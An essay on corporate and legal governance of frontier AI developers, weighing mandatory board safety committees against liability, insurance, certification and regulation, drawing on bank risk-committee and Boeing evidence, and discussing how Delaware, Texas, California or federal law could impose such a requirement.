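A director who wants to delay a release may fear that a competitor will release something just as dangerous and take the company's customers. Suppose two developers have models with the same flaw, and fixing it takes three months. If both wait, each loses $600 million, but if one waits alone, it loses $5 billion because its customers sign long contracts with the other. Each would accept the smaller loss if it trusted the other to wait.

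In a September 2026 essay quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Amodei called for regulating all American frontier developers because that "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Anthropic has abandoned an earlier commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control, which is among the critics' complaints that thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Altman has described the rivalry among developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said that more caution is warranted, according to NPR.

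A mandate would help with this problem less than it seems to, because the two companies' committees could still disagree. One might estimate a 1% chance of disaster and suspend its model, while the other estimated 0.05% and approved a model with the same flaw. If the first committee expected that, it might decide that suspending its model would protect nobody. Giving both committees a veto and the same public duty would at least make them consider the same question. A government order to fix the flaw would bind both companies whatever their committees concluded.

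Some critics think the main commercial benefit comes from applying the same rules to every company. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) notes that reported spending on federal lobbying reached $5.3 billion in 2025. It argues that companies usually want rules, as long as the rules suit them, and that a burden Anthropic has already accepted becomes an advantage if the state imposes it on competitors. The article borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", about illegal liquor sellers who profited from the bans on Sunday sales that preachers wanted. In this case, it says, the party calling for the rules would also profit from them.

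That suspicion is reasonable if the law requires costly outside evaluation. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A young competitor could not afford $200 million a year. But the objection is weak against a board committee. Three directors and their advisers would cost far less, and a revenue threshold would exempt the smallest companies. Delayed model releases would cost more than the committee itself, but established developers would bear that cost too.

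### Letting each company design its own

Delaware law normally lets a board decide how to organize itself, for good reasons. A laboratory with five directors might handle safety best if all five heard every report, because directors outside a safety committee may stop paying attention to the subject. A legislature could also pick the wrong model. If it had required a body like OpenAI's nonprofit board in early 2023, it would have spread that design through the industry months before OpenAI's staff and investors forced the board to reverse its firing of Sam Altman.

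Founders and investors can learn from such failures faster than a legislature can. Fried and Reiter, writing before the share sale, preferred Anthropic's trust to OpenAI's arrangement because a large majority of stockholders could dissolve the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. They call this a "kill switch" and expect future companies to copy it. Anthropic has also planned for its founders' departure in detail that no general statute would contain. Once most of the founders are gone and their special voting stock has expired, its directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

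This is a good argument for a flexible mandate. A statute could require a body with certain powers and let each company choose among a board committee, a trust and a nonprofit's committee. The board would no longer decide whether to have such a body, but it would still largely decide what kind. The objection is stronger against Fan and Nguyen's version, which fixes the number of members and their profession.

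Weiss adds that unusual structures may drive away the investors and talented employees that responsible developers need. Anthropic's initial public offering weakens the claim about investors. The company raised a record $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR, after warning investors that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests. A mandate would also make the structure ordinary, so engineers and investors could not avoid it by choosing another large American developer.

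A more basic weakness of private design is that the people who would suffer most of the $2 trillion in harm do not take part in the negotiations. Founders, investors and employees can bargain over who controls the company and how much profit to risk. But a bargain that suited all of them could still include the gamble that leaves everyone else with an expected loss of $18 billion after the company has paid what it can. Fried and Reiter count the kill switch as a strength because it protects investors from guardians who go too far, but someone worried about the public could reasonably count it as a defect.

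The same is true of private enforcement. Anthropic's lawyers have said that the company and its larger, longer-standing stockholders can sue the trustees. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter observes that stockholders might sue trustees who harmed the company but would be unlikely to sue trustees who allowed an unsafe and profitable plan. Founders who care about the public may still create a better oversight body than a legislature would, but a mandate matters more for companies whose founders don't care about the public.

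### Liability, insurance and regulation

Given the limited-liability example, an obvious alternative is to make the company and its owners pay for more of the harm. Strine would begin with strict liability, so a company whose AI hurt someone would have to pay even if it had been careful. Careful companies might later earn a defense by showing with reliable evidence that their systems were safe. To stop companies from hiding dangerous work in poorly funded subsidiaries, he would also pass liability up the chain of ownership until it reached a company able to pay in full. If there was none, individual investors would owe the rest.

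Only the last step would change the decision in the example. The calculation already assumes that the company pays out everything it has, so strict liability alone would leave stockholders with their expected gain of $3 billion. If they also owed the other $1.8 trillion, they would face the same expected loss as society, $15 billion, and would want the directors to wait. But victims would have to collect from millions of people, many of whom own the stock through a pension fund, and few investors would buy shares on those terms.

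Compulsory insurance would be easier to collect. If the company had to buy another $300 billion of cover, a fair premium for a 1% risk would be $3 billion, which would cancel the stockholders' expected gain. The cover would not need to reach $2 trillion to change this decision, but it would still be far more than an insurer would probably write for one company without government backing. The insurer, like a committee, would also have to decide whether the risk was really 1%.

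Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using liability in nearly the opposite way. The government would authorize and oversee private bodies that certify developers who meet a higher standard of care. Developers could choose whether to apply, and those certified would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Several bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and how they check developers, with safeguards to stop them from competing on leniency. California's SB 813 takes a similar approach.

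In the example, if the disaster would come from misuse, certification would save the company an expected $2 billion in liability, so the company should be willing to spend up to that much on meeting the standard. But once it had the certificate, its stockholders could expect to keep the whole $5 billion from a release. The certifier would have to supply the caution that the threat of lawsuits used to provide. A good certifier could require repairs that bring the risk down from 1%, but a lax one would leave the public worse off than before.

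Ball prefers private bodies because he doubts that a central regulator can adapt quickly enough. Developers update their models almost weekly, and he notes that legal thresholds based on a model's characteristics did not cover the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from later stages of training. He would regulate the whole company instead, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally. That supports one feature of a board committee, its ability to look beyond a single release. Only the developer can take primary responsibility for the safeguards Ball wants, such as watching for illegal requests and giving the government models to test, so an outside certifier would still need someone with authority inside the company. The main advantage of a mandate over Ball's system is that a reckless developer could not opt out.

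Tallarita, quoted in Board Agenda, says even the most creative corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". He thinks good boards can help during a transition, but that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a board to shut it down. A regulator can take all $2 trillion of harm into account without breaching a duty to anyone, and it can give competing developers the same order.

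Amodei's November 2026 principles, as Hot Air summarizes them, would give the government much of this power. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally, or releasing it. The government could block any of those steps if the risk was unacceptable.

This is the only objection that counts against every kind of mandate, including one that gives the committee a veto and changes fiduciary duties. If Congress created a competent agency with the power to block training and release, the committee's veto would mostly duplicate the agency's. The committee might still act sooner, because it could suspend a test the same afternoon, while the agency would have to follow an administrative process. An advisory committee would remain more useful, because the agency would need people inside the company who knew what to report. But Congress has not created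 such an agency, and Trump opposes federal legislation. Until that changes, a required committee only has to be better than the company's ordinary board, which is easier than being better than a competent agency.

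## Have required board committees worked in other industries?

There is little evidence that requiring a board committee makes companies safer. Two teams of economists found no evidence that banks took less risk after they were required to set up risk committees in the wake of the 2008 financial crisis. Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee when it collapsed in 2023, and Boeing had a safety committee when a panel blew off one of its planes in 2024. This record counts against requiring a committee that only monitors and reports. It is much weaker evidence about a committee with a veto and a duty to the public, because the federal rules for banks require neither.

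### Where the requirements come from

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301 requires every listed company to have an audit committee, made up entirely of independent directors, that oversees its financial reporting. Members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company, and a company that breaks the rule loses its stock exchange listing. The rule was only partly new. Romano (2005) points out in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* that the exchanges had required fully independent audit committees since 1999, with some exemptions.

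The rule for banks is a closer model for an AI committee than Item 407 of Regulation S-K, which Fan and Nguyen cite, because Item 407 makes companies disclose their committees but doesn't require any. Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to make large banks set up board risk committees, each with at least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex firm. The requirement originally covered publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets, and Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion in 2018. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, the committee must approve and periodically review the bank's risk policies, hear from the chief risk officer and report to the full board.

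In *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime*, Wishnick describes a dispute in Congress over what board risk committees were for. Senators Schumer and Cantwell wanted to protect stockholders, so their bill covered public companies in every industry. Senator Dodd's bill covered only large financial institutions because he wanted to protect the financial system. Congress mostly followed Dodd. On Wishnick's account, then, the bank committees were meant to protect people who own no stock in the company, as the proposed AI committees would be.

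Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, read the law differently. It applies only to publicly traded banks, which suggests to them that Congress saw a missing committee as a failure that hurt stockholders. Wishnick's reading is more convincing, since the statute requires the Federal Reserve to set standards that protect financial stability. A committee can serve stockholders well and still let the bank take risks that are bad for everyone else, so whether the committees "worked" depends on which purpose a study tests.

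### Sixteen studies of audit committees

Romano reviewed 16 studies of whether companies do better when every member of the audit committee is independent. Some looked at profits or stock returns. Others looked for signs of bad accounting, such as fraud cases and restatements (corrections to published accounts). Ten studies found no benefit from complete independence, and one had inconsistent results. Five found a benefit, but Romano considered three of those unreliable because their methods were flawed. She concluded that Congress should make complete independence optional.

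A few of the studies found that having a financial expert on the committee mattered more than complete independence. She thought Congress had reversed these priorities by requiring complete independence but requiring companies only to disclose whether they had an expert and, if not, why.

Romano's review is good evidence that replacing the last insider on a mostly independent committee does little. It doesn't show that audit committees are useless, because the studies compared committees with different members, and she says the results on majority-independent committees are mixed. The companies had also mostly chosen their own directors, which could bias the results in either direction. She notes that well-run companies may both appoint experts and keep accurate accounts, which would make experts look more useful than they are. But a company with messy accounts might appoint more outsiders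 to reassure investors, which would hide a real benefit of independence.

Later evidence is also unfavorable to the law. According to the University of Michigan's *Faith in independent directors misplaced* (2017), the number and size of class-action settlements had not fallen 15 years after the act, and both executives and outside directors were still manipulating the timing of stock option grants to make them more valuable. The settlements are weak evidence, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the act. The manipulation of option grants is more worrying, because Congress had relied on outside directors to stop abuses.

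An AI committee needs more than independent members. Fan and Nguyen address this by requiring experts, although Tallarita's worry that AI experts may share the engineers' blind spots still applies.

### Banks that had no choice

Dodd-Frank gave economists a better test because it required risk committees at some banks that had not chosen to have them. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) examines 94 publicly traded banks between 2005 and 2015. Some of the banks covered by the law already had a risk committee when it passed in 2010, and the others had until 2015 to create one. If committees reduce risk, risk should have fallen further at the banks that had to add one.

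The economists found that requiring a board risk committee did not reduce bank risk, which they measured by how much a bank's stock price moved from day to day and by its average loss on the worst 5% of trading days. They also found no effect when they compared banks on either side of the requirement's $10 billion threshold, using banks with between $3 billion and $17 billion in assets. They found weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer, which the law required of banks with at least $50 billion, made banks riskier. Balasubramanyan and colleagues reached the same conclusion about both requirements in the published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*.

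Risk fell across the banking industry after Dodd-Frank passed, but the law also introduced stress tests and limits on banks' trading, which may have caused the decline. Banks also wrote more about risk. The average bank's annual report used the word "risk" 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

Stulz and colleagues studied a longer period, 2003 to 2018, and also found no drop in risk at banks that set up a committee because the law required it. Banks that had done so voluntarily had smaller losses on their worst trading days, but more volatile stock prices and lower returns. The best results came from voluntary committees with expert members. An increase from no experts to half the committee was associated with a fall in nonperforming loans (loans that borrowers have stopped repaying) equal to 0.25% of the bank's assets. That is large compared with the 2006 average of 0.5% at banks with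 committees.

This finding deserves some caution. In 2006, only 24 of the 61 large banks in the sample had a risk committee, so the voluntary group is small. In a 2021 version of the paper, Stulz and colleagues reported only that setting up a committee did not reduce risk on average. And a well-managed bank might both recruit experts and make good loans, even if its committee adds little.

On committees that banks set up after the law passed, however, more expertise was associated with both higher loan losses and higher profits. One explanation is that directors take bigger risks when they trust their risk figures. A committee at an AI company could have the same effect. Its board might release a model because experts had checked the tests, when a board that knew nothing about the model's dangers might have delayed it out of nervousness. Releasing the model would be the better decision if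 the tests were good, but it could cause serious harm if they missed a danger.

#### What the committees do all day

In 2017, one of Stulz's co-authors interviewed 19 people who chaired risk committees, 14 of them at banks. On average, they reported spending 54% of their meeting time on regulatory issues, such as preparing for inspections. All those asked about their main contact at the company named the chief risk officer, and most spoke to him in person as well as by phone. None of the chairs whose boards had formed a committee because of the law wanted to return risk oversight to the audit committee. One chair said that his committee looked for hazards ahead, while the audit committee reviewed what had already happened.

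Stulz and colleagues conclude that these committees monitor actively and don't simply approve whatever management proposes. That may be right, but few people would admit that their own committee simply approves proposals. The chairs rated how often they disagreed with management over risk policy at 1.7 on average, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (the maximum). This could mean that managers fixed problems before the committee had to object, or that the committee seldom objected.

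### Disasters are too rare to count

Neither bank study can show whether committees prevent catastrophes. Balasubramanyan and colleagues excluded banks that failed or were acquired, so their comparison would probably miss the effect if committees saved a few banks from collapse.

Including the failures might not have helped much. Suppose a committee halves a bank's chance of failing in any year from 1% to 0.5%, which would be a great success. Among 50 banks over five years, we would expect 2.5 failures without committees and 1.25 with them, a difference small enough that it could easily be luck.

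AI companies are even harder to study because there are so few of them. Six companies signed the White House accord. If each had a 1% chance of causing a disaster every year, one would expect 0.6 disasters in ten years without committees and 0.3 with committees that halved the risk. Legislators therefore can't judge a mandate by counting disasters, at least not in time to use the answer. They would have to look at smaller things, such as whether the committee heard about dangerous faults and how quickly the company fixed them.

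The bank studies also measured stock prices and loan losses, which reflect what happened to the bank and its investors but are a poor substitute for harm to the public. None of these studies measured injuries or deaths, so they can't show whether a board committee makes a factory, an airline or an AI laboratory less dangerous to other people.

### Committees without a public duty

The bank committees may have failed to reduce risk partly because nobody clearly told them to put the public first. Wishnick found that the Federal Reserve's rules list many procedures for the committees but mostly leave out their purpose. The exception is a rule about the risk of running out of cash, which applies to banks with at least $100 billion in assets.

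He then read the risk committee charters of the 16 largest banks. Ten never mention safety, soundness or financial stability. JPMorgan Chase's charter gives the committee a duty to try to preserve the safety and soundness of the company's insured banks. Comparing the few banks with such language to the rest would be a better test of a public duty, though 16 banks is a very small sample.

At all the banks Wishnick studied, risk committee members also received the same mix of cash and stock as other directors, apart from any extra cash for committee work. JPMorgan Chase paid each director $100,000 in cash and $250,000 in stock in 2023, and paid risk committee members another $15,000. A director paid mostly in stock has the same financial reason to accept a profitable risk whether or not he sits on the risk committee.

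The economists mostly tested committees that served stockholders. Their results are good evidence against copying the Dodd-Frank model for AI. Supporters of a stronger mandate can fairly reply that nobody has tried one, but that means there is also no evidence that one would work.

### Thirty-one warnings

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had almost everything that supporters of a weak mandate would want: a risk committee that met the federal requirement, a regulator with the right to inspect its books, and written warnings about its problems. According to Wishnick, the committee tolerated breaches of important internal risk controls and approved transactions that left the bank more exposed to rising interest rates. The bank also relied heavily on deposits above the $250,000 limit for federal insurance, which depositors had good reason to withdraw at the first sign of trouble.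 The failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund $16.1 billion.

The Federal Reserve's review (2023) called Silicon Valley Bank's failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and found that the board had failed to hold senior leaders accountable, but it also blamed the Fed's own supervisors. When the bank failed, it had 31 open warnings from supervisors, three times the average for similar banks, according to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). Yet supervisors had continued to rate it well. The Los Angeles Times' *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank execs and itself in bank failure* (2023) describes a culture in which supervisors were unwilling to be hard on management even when they saw problems growing.

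More reporting might not have saved this bank. The basic danger was familiar, and supervisors had documented many of the bank's weaknesses, but no one was willing to force the managers to change course. An AI committee that receives a quarterly report and asks management to fix the problems in it could fail in the same way.

The directors also had little to fear from the Federal Reserve. Federal banking law lets it take action against individual directors for unsafe practices, a power that no American AI regulator appears to have. Wishnick found that the Federal Reserve had acted against three banks over problems with risk committee oversight, mostly because of poor procedures. It had taken no action over Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which runs the insurance fund, has pursued lawsuits over the bank's failure.

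Other committees have missed large risks. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) notes that JPMorgan Chase had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012. Credit Suisse's American risk committee allowed lending to one rich person's investment firm that cost the bank $5.5 billion. These cases show that having a committee doesn't guarantee that a bank will avoid large losses, but they can't show how often committees fail, because nobody publishes reviews of the losses that committees prevent.

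### Boeing before and after

Boeing's board set up a safety committee after the two 737 MAX crashes, though no statute required it to. The board strengthened the committee in its $237.5 million settlement with stockholders. The settlement required as many expert directors as Fan and Nguyen would require at an AI startup.

The committee met often and received detailed reports, but it did not prevent the door plug accident of January 2024. The directors knew that employees were wrongly stamping work as complete and that management had made little progress in stopping it. The judge found no bad faith in their response, but a board can act in good faith and still run an ineffective safety program.

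Two crashes killed 346 people before Boeing had the committee, and the door plug failure afterwards caused eight minor injuries. But the crashes also brought scrutiny from regulators, prosecutors and reporters, so nobody can say how much of any improvement came from the committee. The small number of injuries was probably partly luck, since a hole in an airplane at 15,000 feet could easily have killed someone.

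The two kinds of accident suggest that a committee is more useful for catching design flaws than mistakes by individual crews. The crashes involved software that relied on a single sensor, and a director with engineering experience could have asked in a meeting what would happen if that sensor failed. No director could have known whether a particular crew had put four bolts back. A director could only have asked whether the company had a reliable way of checking such work and, if it didn't, insisted on a better one.

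An AI committee would have a similar advantage with decisions that reach the board. It could ask why the company wants to release a model with a known flaw, or why a cybersecurity test should continue after engineers notice suspicious activity. It would be much less likely to catch an engineer who gives a test agent internet access by mistake.

### What an AI committee could rely on

An audit committee can rely on accounting standards, which set out how to record the company's money, and on an outside auditor, who examines the result. A bank's risk committee has less to rely on. Stulz and colleagues note that no standard rulebook exists for the forward-looking measures it uses, such as estimates of how much the bank could lose on a very bad day. But those measures are still expressed in money, and federal examiners inspect the bank regularly.

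AI safety has only the beginnings of either kind of support in 2026. The outside auditors that the White House accord calls for have no common method of testing, and they may have little to audit against until the companies commit to minimum standards for their internal controls. California's large developers write the safety frameworks they must follow, and incident reports give the state much less oversight than inspectors in the laboratory would. The European Union's code of practice goes further by involving the regulator and, in most cases, outside evaluators.

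This leaves directors of AI companies unsure what adequate oversight looks like. Mondaq contrasts them with public company directors, who have a baseline for compliance in the audit committee rules. A mandate would supply part of such a baseline by specifying what body directors must set up and whom it must hear from. Directors would still have to judge how much risk is acceptable and whether a test that found no danger was any good.

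Even experienced inspectors can focus on the wrong things. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance that would make supervisors assess future risks as well as a bank's current finances. An AI inspector would have to do the same for models whose abilities nobody has measured yet, with far less experience to learn from.

The lack of standards makes an AI committee harder to run, but it is also a reason to have one. Stulz and colleagues argue that a risk committee is most valuable when a company's risks are complex and don't show up in ordinary accounts. They found that large, complex banks were the most likely to create committees before the law required it. Frontier developers resemble those banks much more than a small lender whose accounts show its bad loans. The finding that mandatory committees had no effect may therefore understate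 their value at AI companies, because some of the banks that Dodd-Frank covered probably didn't need a separate committee.

Stulz and colleagues found limited evidence that banks were less likely to have a risk committee if more of their directors had joined under the current chief executive. At Meta and xAI, a founder effectively controls who sits on the board. A mandate would matter most at companies like these, whose leaders may not want a safety committee, but the founder could fill it with people who rarely object. The committee would then probably do no better than the ones banks were forced to create.

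Wishnick suggests ways to make the bank committees serve the public better, and each could be adapted for AI. Regulators could write the public purpose into committee charters, change how members are paid, and take action against individual directors when a committee fails at its basic task. He acknowledges that such changes could make directors harder to recruit and managers less willing to share information. Outside scrutiny would also help. Stulz and colleagues point out that bank regulators read the minutes of risk committee meetings, which limits how passive a committee can be. But these committees spend about half their time on regulatory business, so a legislature that wants an AI committee to look for new dangers should keep its list of required tasks short.

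## Who could impose the requirement, and could companies escape it?

Congress could require a safety body at every large American AI developer, and a company could hardly escape without leaving the American market. If a state wrote the requirement into its corporate law, it would bind only companies incorporated there, and they could reincorporate in another state by holding a vote and filing papers. A state would do better to make a safety body a condition of developing or selling frontier models, though Congress may bar states from doing this.

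### One corporation, one state's law

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a corporation, its directors and its stockholders. A California judge would ordinarily apply Delaware law to a stockholder's suit against the directors of the hypothetical Larkspur AI, a Delaware corporation, even if its offices were in San Francisco and its data center in Tennessee. The usual reason, which the U.S. Supreme Court gave in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), is that a corporation could otherwise face conflicting demands. Larkspur could publish different safety reports for California and New York, but it has only one board, and no committee of that board could satisfy both states if one barred committee members from owning stock and the other required them to own some.

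The doctrine does not cover a company's dealings with outsiders, so Larkspur has to obey California's pollution and wage laws. A safety committee requirement is hard to classify because it regulates directors in order to protect outsiders.

An amendment to Delaware's corporation statute would reach most of the leading AI developers. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's business, and Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, have long been Delaware corporations. The amendment would not reach Elon Musk's xAI, because its owner, SpaceX, is a Texas corporation.

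The amendment would also have to deal with subsidiaries. Larkspur could move its training work into a Nevada subsidiary, or into a limited liability company, which Delaware's corporation statute doesn't govern. The amendment could cover any Delaware corporation whose subsidiaries train frontier models, so that the parent's board would still need a committee.

### The market for charters

Delaware earns a large part of its revenue from companies that incorporate there, and its lawmakers know those companies can leave. New Jersey was the leading state for incorporation until 1913, when Governor Woodrow Wilson signed strict antitrust laws. Corporations moved to Delaware, and most stayed there after New Jersey repealed the laws.

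William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that this competition was a "race for the bottom", because managers choose where to incorporate and prefer states that leave them alone. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for stock with poor legal protection, so states gain by protecting stockholders well. Both were asking whether competition is good for stockholders, and on either account a state has little to gain by protecting people who own no stock, since they neither choose where a company incorporates nor buy its shares.

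The latest round of departures from Delaware began in January 2024, when a Delaware judge voided Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. SpaceX left two weeks later, according to *Why SpaceX's S-1 Is the Century's Most Important Corporate Document*, from the admiring newsletter Amuse on X. Tesla then reincorporated in Texas, and the Delaware Supreme Court later restored the package, according to CNA's *SpaceX would get enhanced protection from Texas laws, filing says* (2026). In early 2025 Meta was reportedly considering leaving too.

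Delaware's legislature responded with SB 21, which became law in March 2025, about five weeks after its introduction. SB 21 makes it easier for a company to protect a deal with its controlling stockholder from challenge, and it strengthens the presumption that certain directors of listed companies are independent. It also limits stockholders mostly to inspecting formal records, such as minutes and the papers that directors received. If a Larkspur engineer warned about a dangerous model by email, a stockholder would usually not see the warning unless someone had given it to the board.

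After moving this fast to keep companies, Delaware's legislature is unlikely to be the first to give a committee the power to halt a company's main business. The state would lose little tax revenue if the AI developers left, because its annual franchise tax is capped at $250,000 even for the largest corporation. The legislature would worry more that thousands of other companies would see the mandate as a sign of what it might require of them next.

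### What Texas and Nevada offer

In 2025, Texas enacted SB 29, which wrote the business judgment rule into statute. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its 2026 share sale, plaintiffs must rebut at least one of the rule's presumptions, such as good faith, and also prove that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the corporation's powers. The Texas Lawbook contrasts Texas's approach with Delaware's tradition, in which a judge can still forbid conduct that is legally possible but inequitable.

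SB 29 doesn't plainly abolish the duty of oversight, because SpaceX directors who consciously ignored a clear warning about an xAI model might still be guilty of intentional misconduct. But it provides that directors don't breach their duties merely by departing from other states' court decisions, so a Texas judge could decline to follow the Blue Bell and Boeing rulings.

The bigger obstacle is getting into court. In Delaware, a stockholder needs only one share to bring an ordinary derivative suit. Texas lets a listed company require plaintiffs to hold up to 3% of its outstanding shares, and SpaceX chose the maximum, which was worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Stockholders can combine their holdings, but a charity worried about AI safety could not realistically assemble that much. SpaceX reports that a federal district court has already enforced a similar threshold at another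 Texas company. SpaceX's bylaws also send nearly all internal disputes to the Texas Business Court, without juries or class actions.

To get a vote on creating a safety committee, stockholders would need to hold 3% of the voting shares for at least six months and solicit the holders of 67% of the votes. Musk, who has a majority of the votes, could still defeat the proposal alone.

Nevada protects directors and officers in much the same way, generally making them pay damages only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Its statute also lets directors consider employees, communities and society, without requiring them to treat any one group's interests as dominant. Both cautious and reckless boards would have more freedom there than at an ordinary Delaware corporation.

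Neither state's protection covers a knowing violation of law. If Congress or California validly required a safety body and SpaceX's directors knowingly refused to set one up, the Texas presumptions would not shield them from damages. But someone would have to hold $53 billion of stock to bring the suit, so the requirement would need a public enforcer.

### Would companies leave?

A company can leave Delaware by converting to a Texas or Nevada corporation if its board proposes the move and holders of a majority of its outstanding stock approve. In a 2025 case over Tripadvisor's plan to move to Nevada, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the business judgment rule protects such a decision even if it lowers the risk that directors and a controlling stockholder will be sued, at least when no particular lawsuit is pending or expected.

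Reincorporating elsewhere might cost Larkspur a few million dollars in legal work, while a single 90-day suspension of a model would cost it $600 million. Its directors could truthfully tell stockholders that the move was good for them. An advisory committee would be a much smaller burden, and hardly any company would reincorporate to avoid paying three directors. A state's corporate law can therefore impose an advisory committee more reliably than one that could suspend a model, though the advisory committee would do less.

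Some companies would find it harder to go than Larkspur would:

- Anthropic's founders control most of the votes on general matters, but a conversion has to start with the board, so the company's trust could try to stop it through the directors it elects.
- OpenAI's agreement with California binds the nonprofit that controls the company, wherever the business itself incorporates, so moving the business to Texas would not end the agreement.
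- Meta has no such body. If Mark Zuckerberg wanted to move, he would have enough votes to approve it.

Publicity would also discourage companies from moving, since hospitals and banks might dislike a supplier that had moved to avoid a safety committee. Investors may also dislike Texas's limits on lawsuits and pay less for the stock. A founder with a majority of the votes can ignore these pressures more easily.

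### Reaching into the boardroom from California

California has twice tried to apply its own rules to companies incorporated elsewhere. Section 2115 of its Corporations Code covers companies that do more than half their business in California and have more than half their voting stock held by Californians. In 2005, Examen, a Delaware corporation, planned a merger. California law would have given its preferred stockholders a separate vote, which would have let VantagePoint, a venture capital firm that owned about 83% of the preferred stock, block the deal. Under Delaware law, all the stockholders would vote together.

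In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court held that only Delaware law applied, treating the internal affairs doctrine as a constitutional rule. California's courts don't have to accept that view of the Constitution, and the U.S. Supreme Court has not settled the question. Section 2115 would be little help with AI anyway, because it exempts companies listed on the major exchanges.

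In 2018, California went further with SB 826, which required listed companies headquartered in the state, wherever they had incorporated, to have at least one woman on the board by the end of 2019 and as many as three by the end of 2021. A first violation could cost $100,000. A Los Angeles judge struck the law down in May 2022 because it treated people differently by sex, violating the state constitution's guarantee of equal protection. A companion law on directors from underrepresented communities failed on similar grounds.

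A safety committee requirement raises no such problem, so these rulings are weak evidence against its legality. But they left open whether California may regulate the board of a Delaware corporation at all. A state that passed a safety mandate would have to litigate that question from the beginning, probably against several of the world's richest companies.

California would have one helpful precedent. In *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), the former chief executive of a Delaware corporation claimed that the board had removed him for objecting to possibly unlawful conduct. The California appeal court applied California law because punishing someone for such a complaint affects the public as well as the company. Preventing mass casualties is at least as much a public concern. However, a statute requiring a board committee would govern how a company composes its board, which is much closer to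 the core of the internal affairs doctrine than a ban on retaliating against whistleblowers.

### Regulating the model instead

A state could avoid much of this difficulty by regulating how models are developed and offered. California could forbid anyone to train a frontier model in the state, or offer one to people there, unless a safety body with specified powers had reviewed it. SB 53 already applies to developers wherever they are incorporated. To avoid a rule like this, Larkspur would have to move its researchers out of California and give up its customers there, even if it converted into a Texas corporation.

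In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The decision makes a rule about what may be sold in California easier to defend, though the case did not involve corporate boards.

A judge might treat the statute as corporate law if it required three directors, limited how stockholders could remove them and rewrote their fiduciary duties. That would be less likely if the statute required written approval from a safety body, let the company choose whether that body is a board committee, a trust or a panel of outside experts, and put a legal duty on the people who sign. States already do something similar with licensed engineers, who must seal certain building plans and can lose their licenses for approving unsafe ones.

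This translation could keep most of the illustrative clause, including the reports to the committee, the veto and the penalty. The protection against removal is the hardest part to keep. California could punish Larkspur for retaliating against someone who refused to sign, but it might not be able to stop stockholders from voting a director out.

The remaining way to escape the requirement is to develop models in another state. Larkspur could train and test its models in Tennessee and seek California's approval only before selling them in California. The requirement would then do nothing about accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

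### Bargains with attorneys general

Delaware's and California's attorneys general obtained terms from OpenAI without a new law because they could have objected to a charity's plan to restructure a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A company can't escape that kind of agreement by reincorporating.

But few other developers need an attorney general's consent for anything comparable. Anthropic and xAI began as businesses, so there was no charity to protect. Even at OpenAI, the attorneys general had the most leverage before the restructuring. They can enforce the terms they got, but they would probably need another transaction, or evidence of a breach, to obtain a stronger committee. Democrats won attorney general offices in five more states in November 2026, including Texas, according to Lau and colleagues. The Texas attorney general can investigate SpaceX under existing law but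 can't order it to create a committee that no statute requires.

### Listing rules or a direct federal law

Congress can override the internal affairs doctrine, and has done so for the audit committees of listed companies and the risk committees of large banks. It could bar stock exchanges from listing a frontier developer that has no safety committee. This rule would cover both Anthropic and SpaceX, even though they are incorporated in different states. It would not cover OpenAI while it remains private, and it would give every private developer another reason to delay listing.

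The Securities and Exchange Commission probably could not impose the rule without Congress. In 1990 a federal appeals court struck down the commission's attempt to use listing rules to set stockholders' voting rights. The exchanges could act on their own, but their existing rules excuse controlled companies from several requirements about independent directors. SpaceX says it will use some of those exemptions, and Anthropic has already used one, according to Reuters. Controlled companies must still have an independent audit committee, and Congress would have to make a safety committee mandatory for them too.

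A direct federal requirement would be simpler. It could cover anyone who trains a large enough model in the United States or sells access to one there, whether listed or private, a corporation or a limited liability company. If Larkspur reincorporated in Singapore, it would still have to comply in order to serve American customers.

### What the federal bills would do to state mandates

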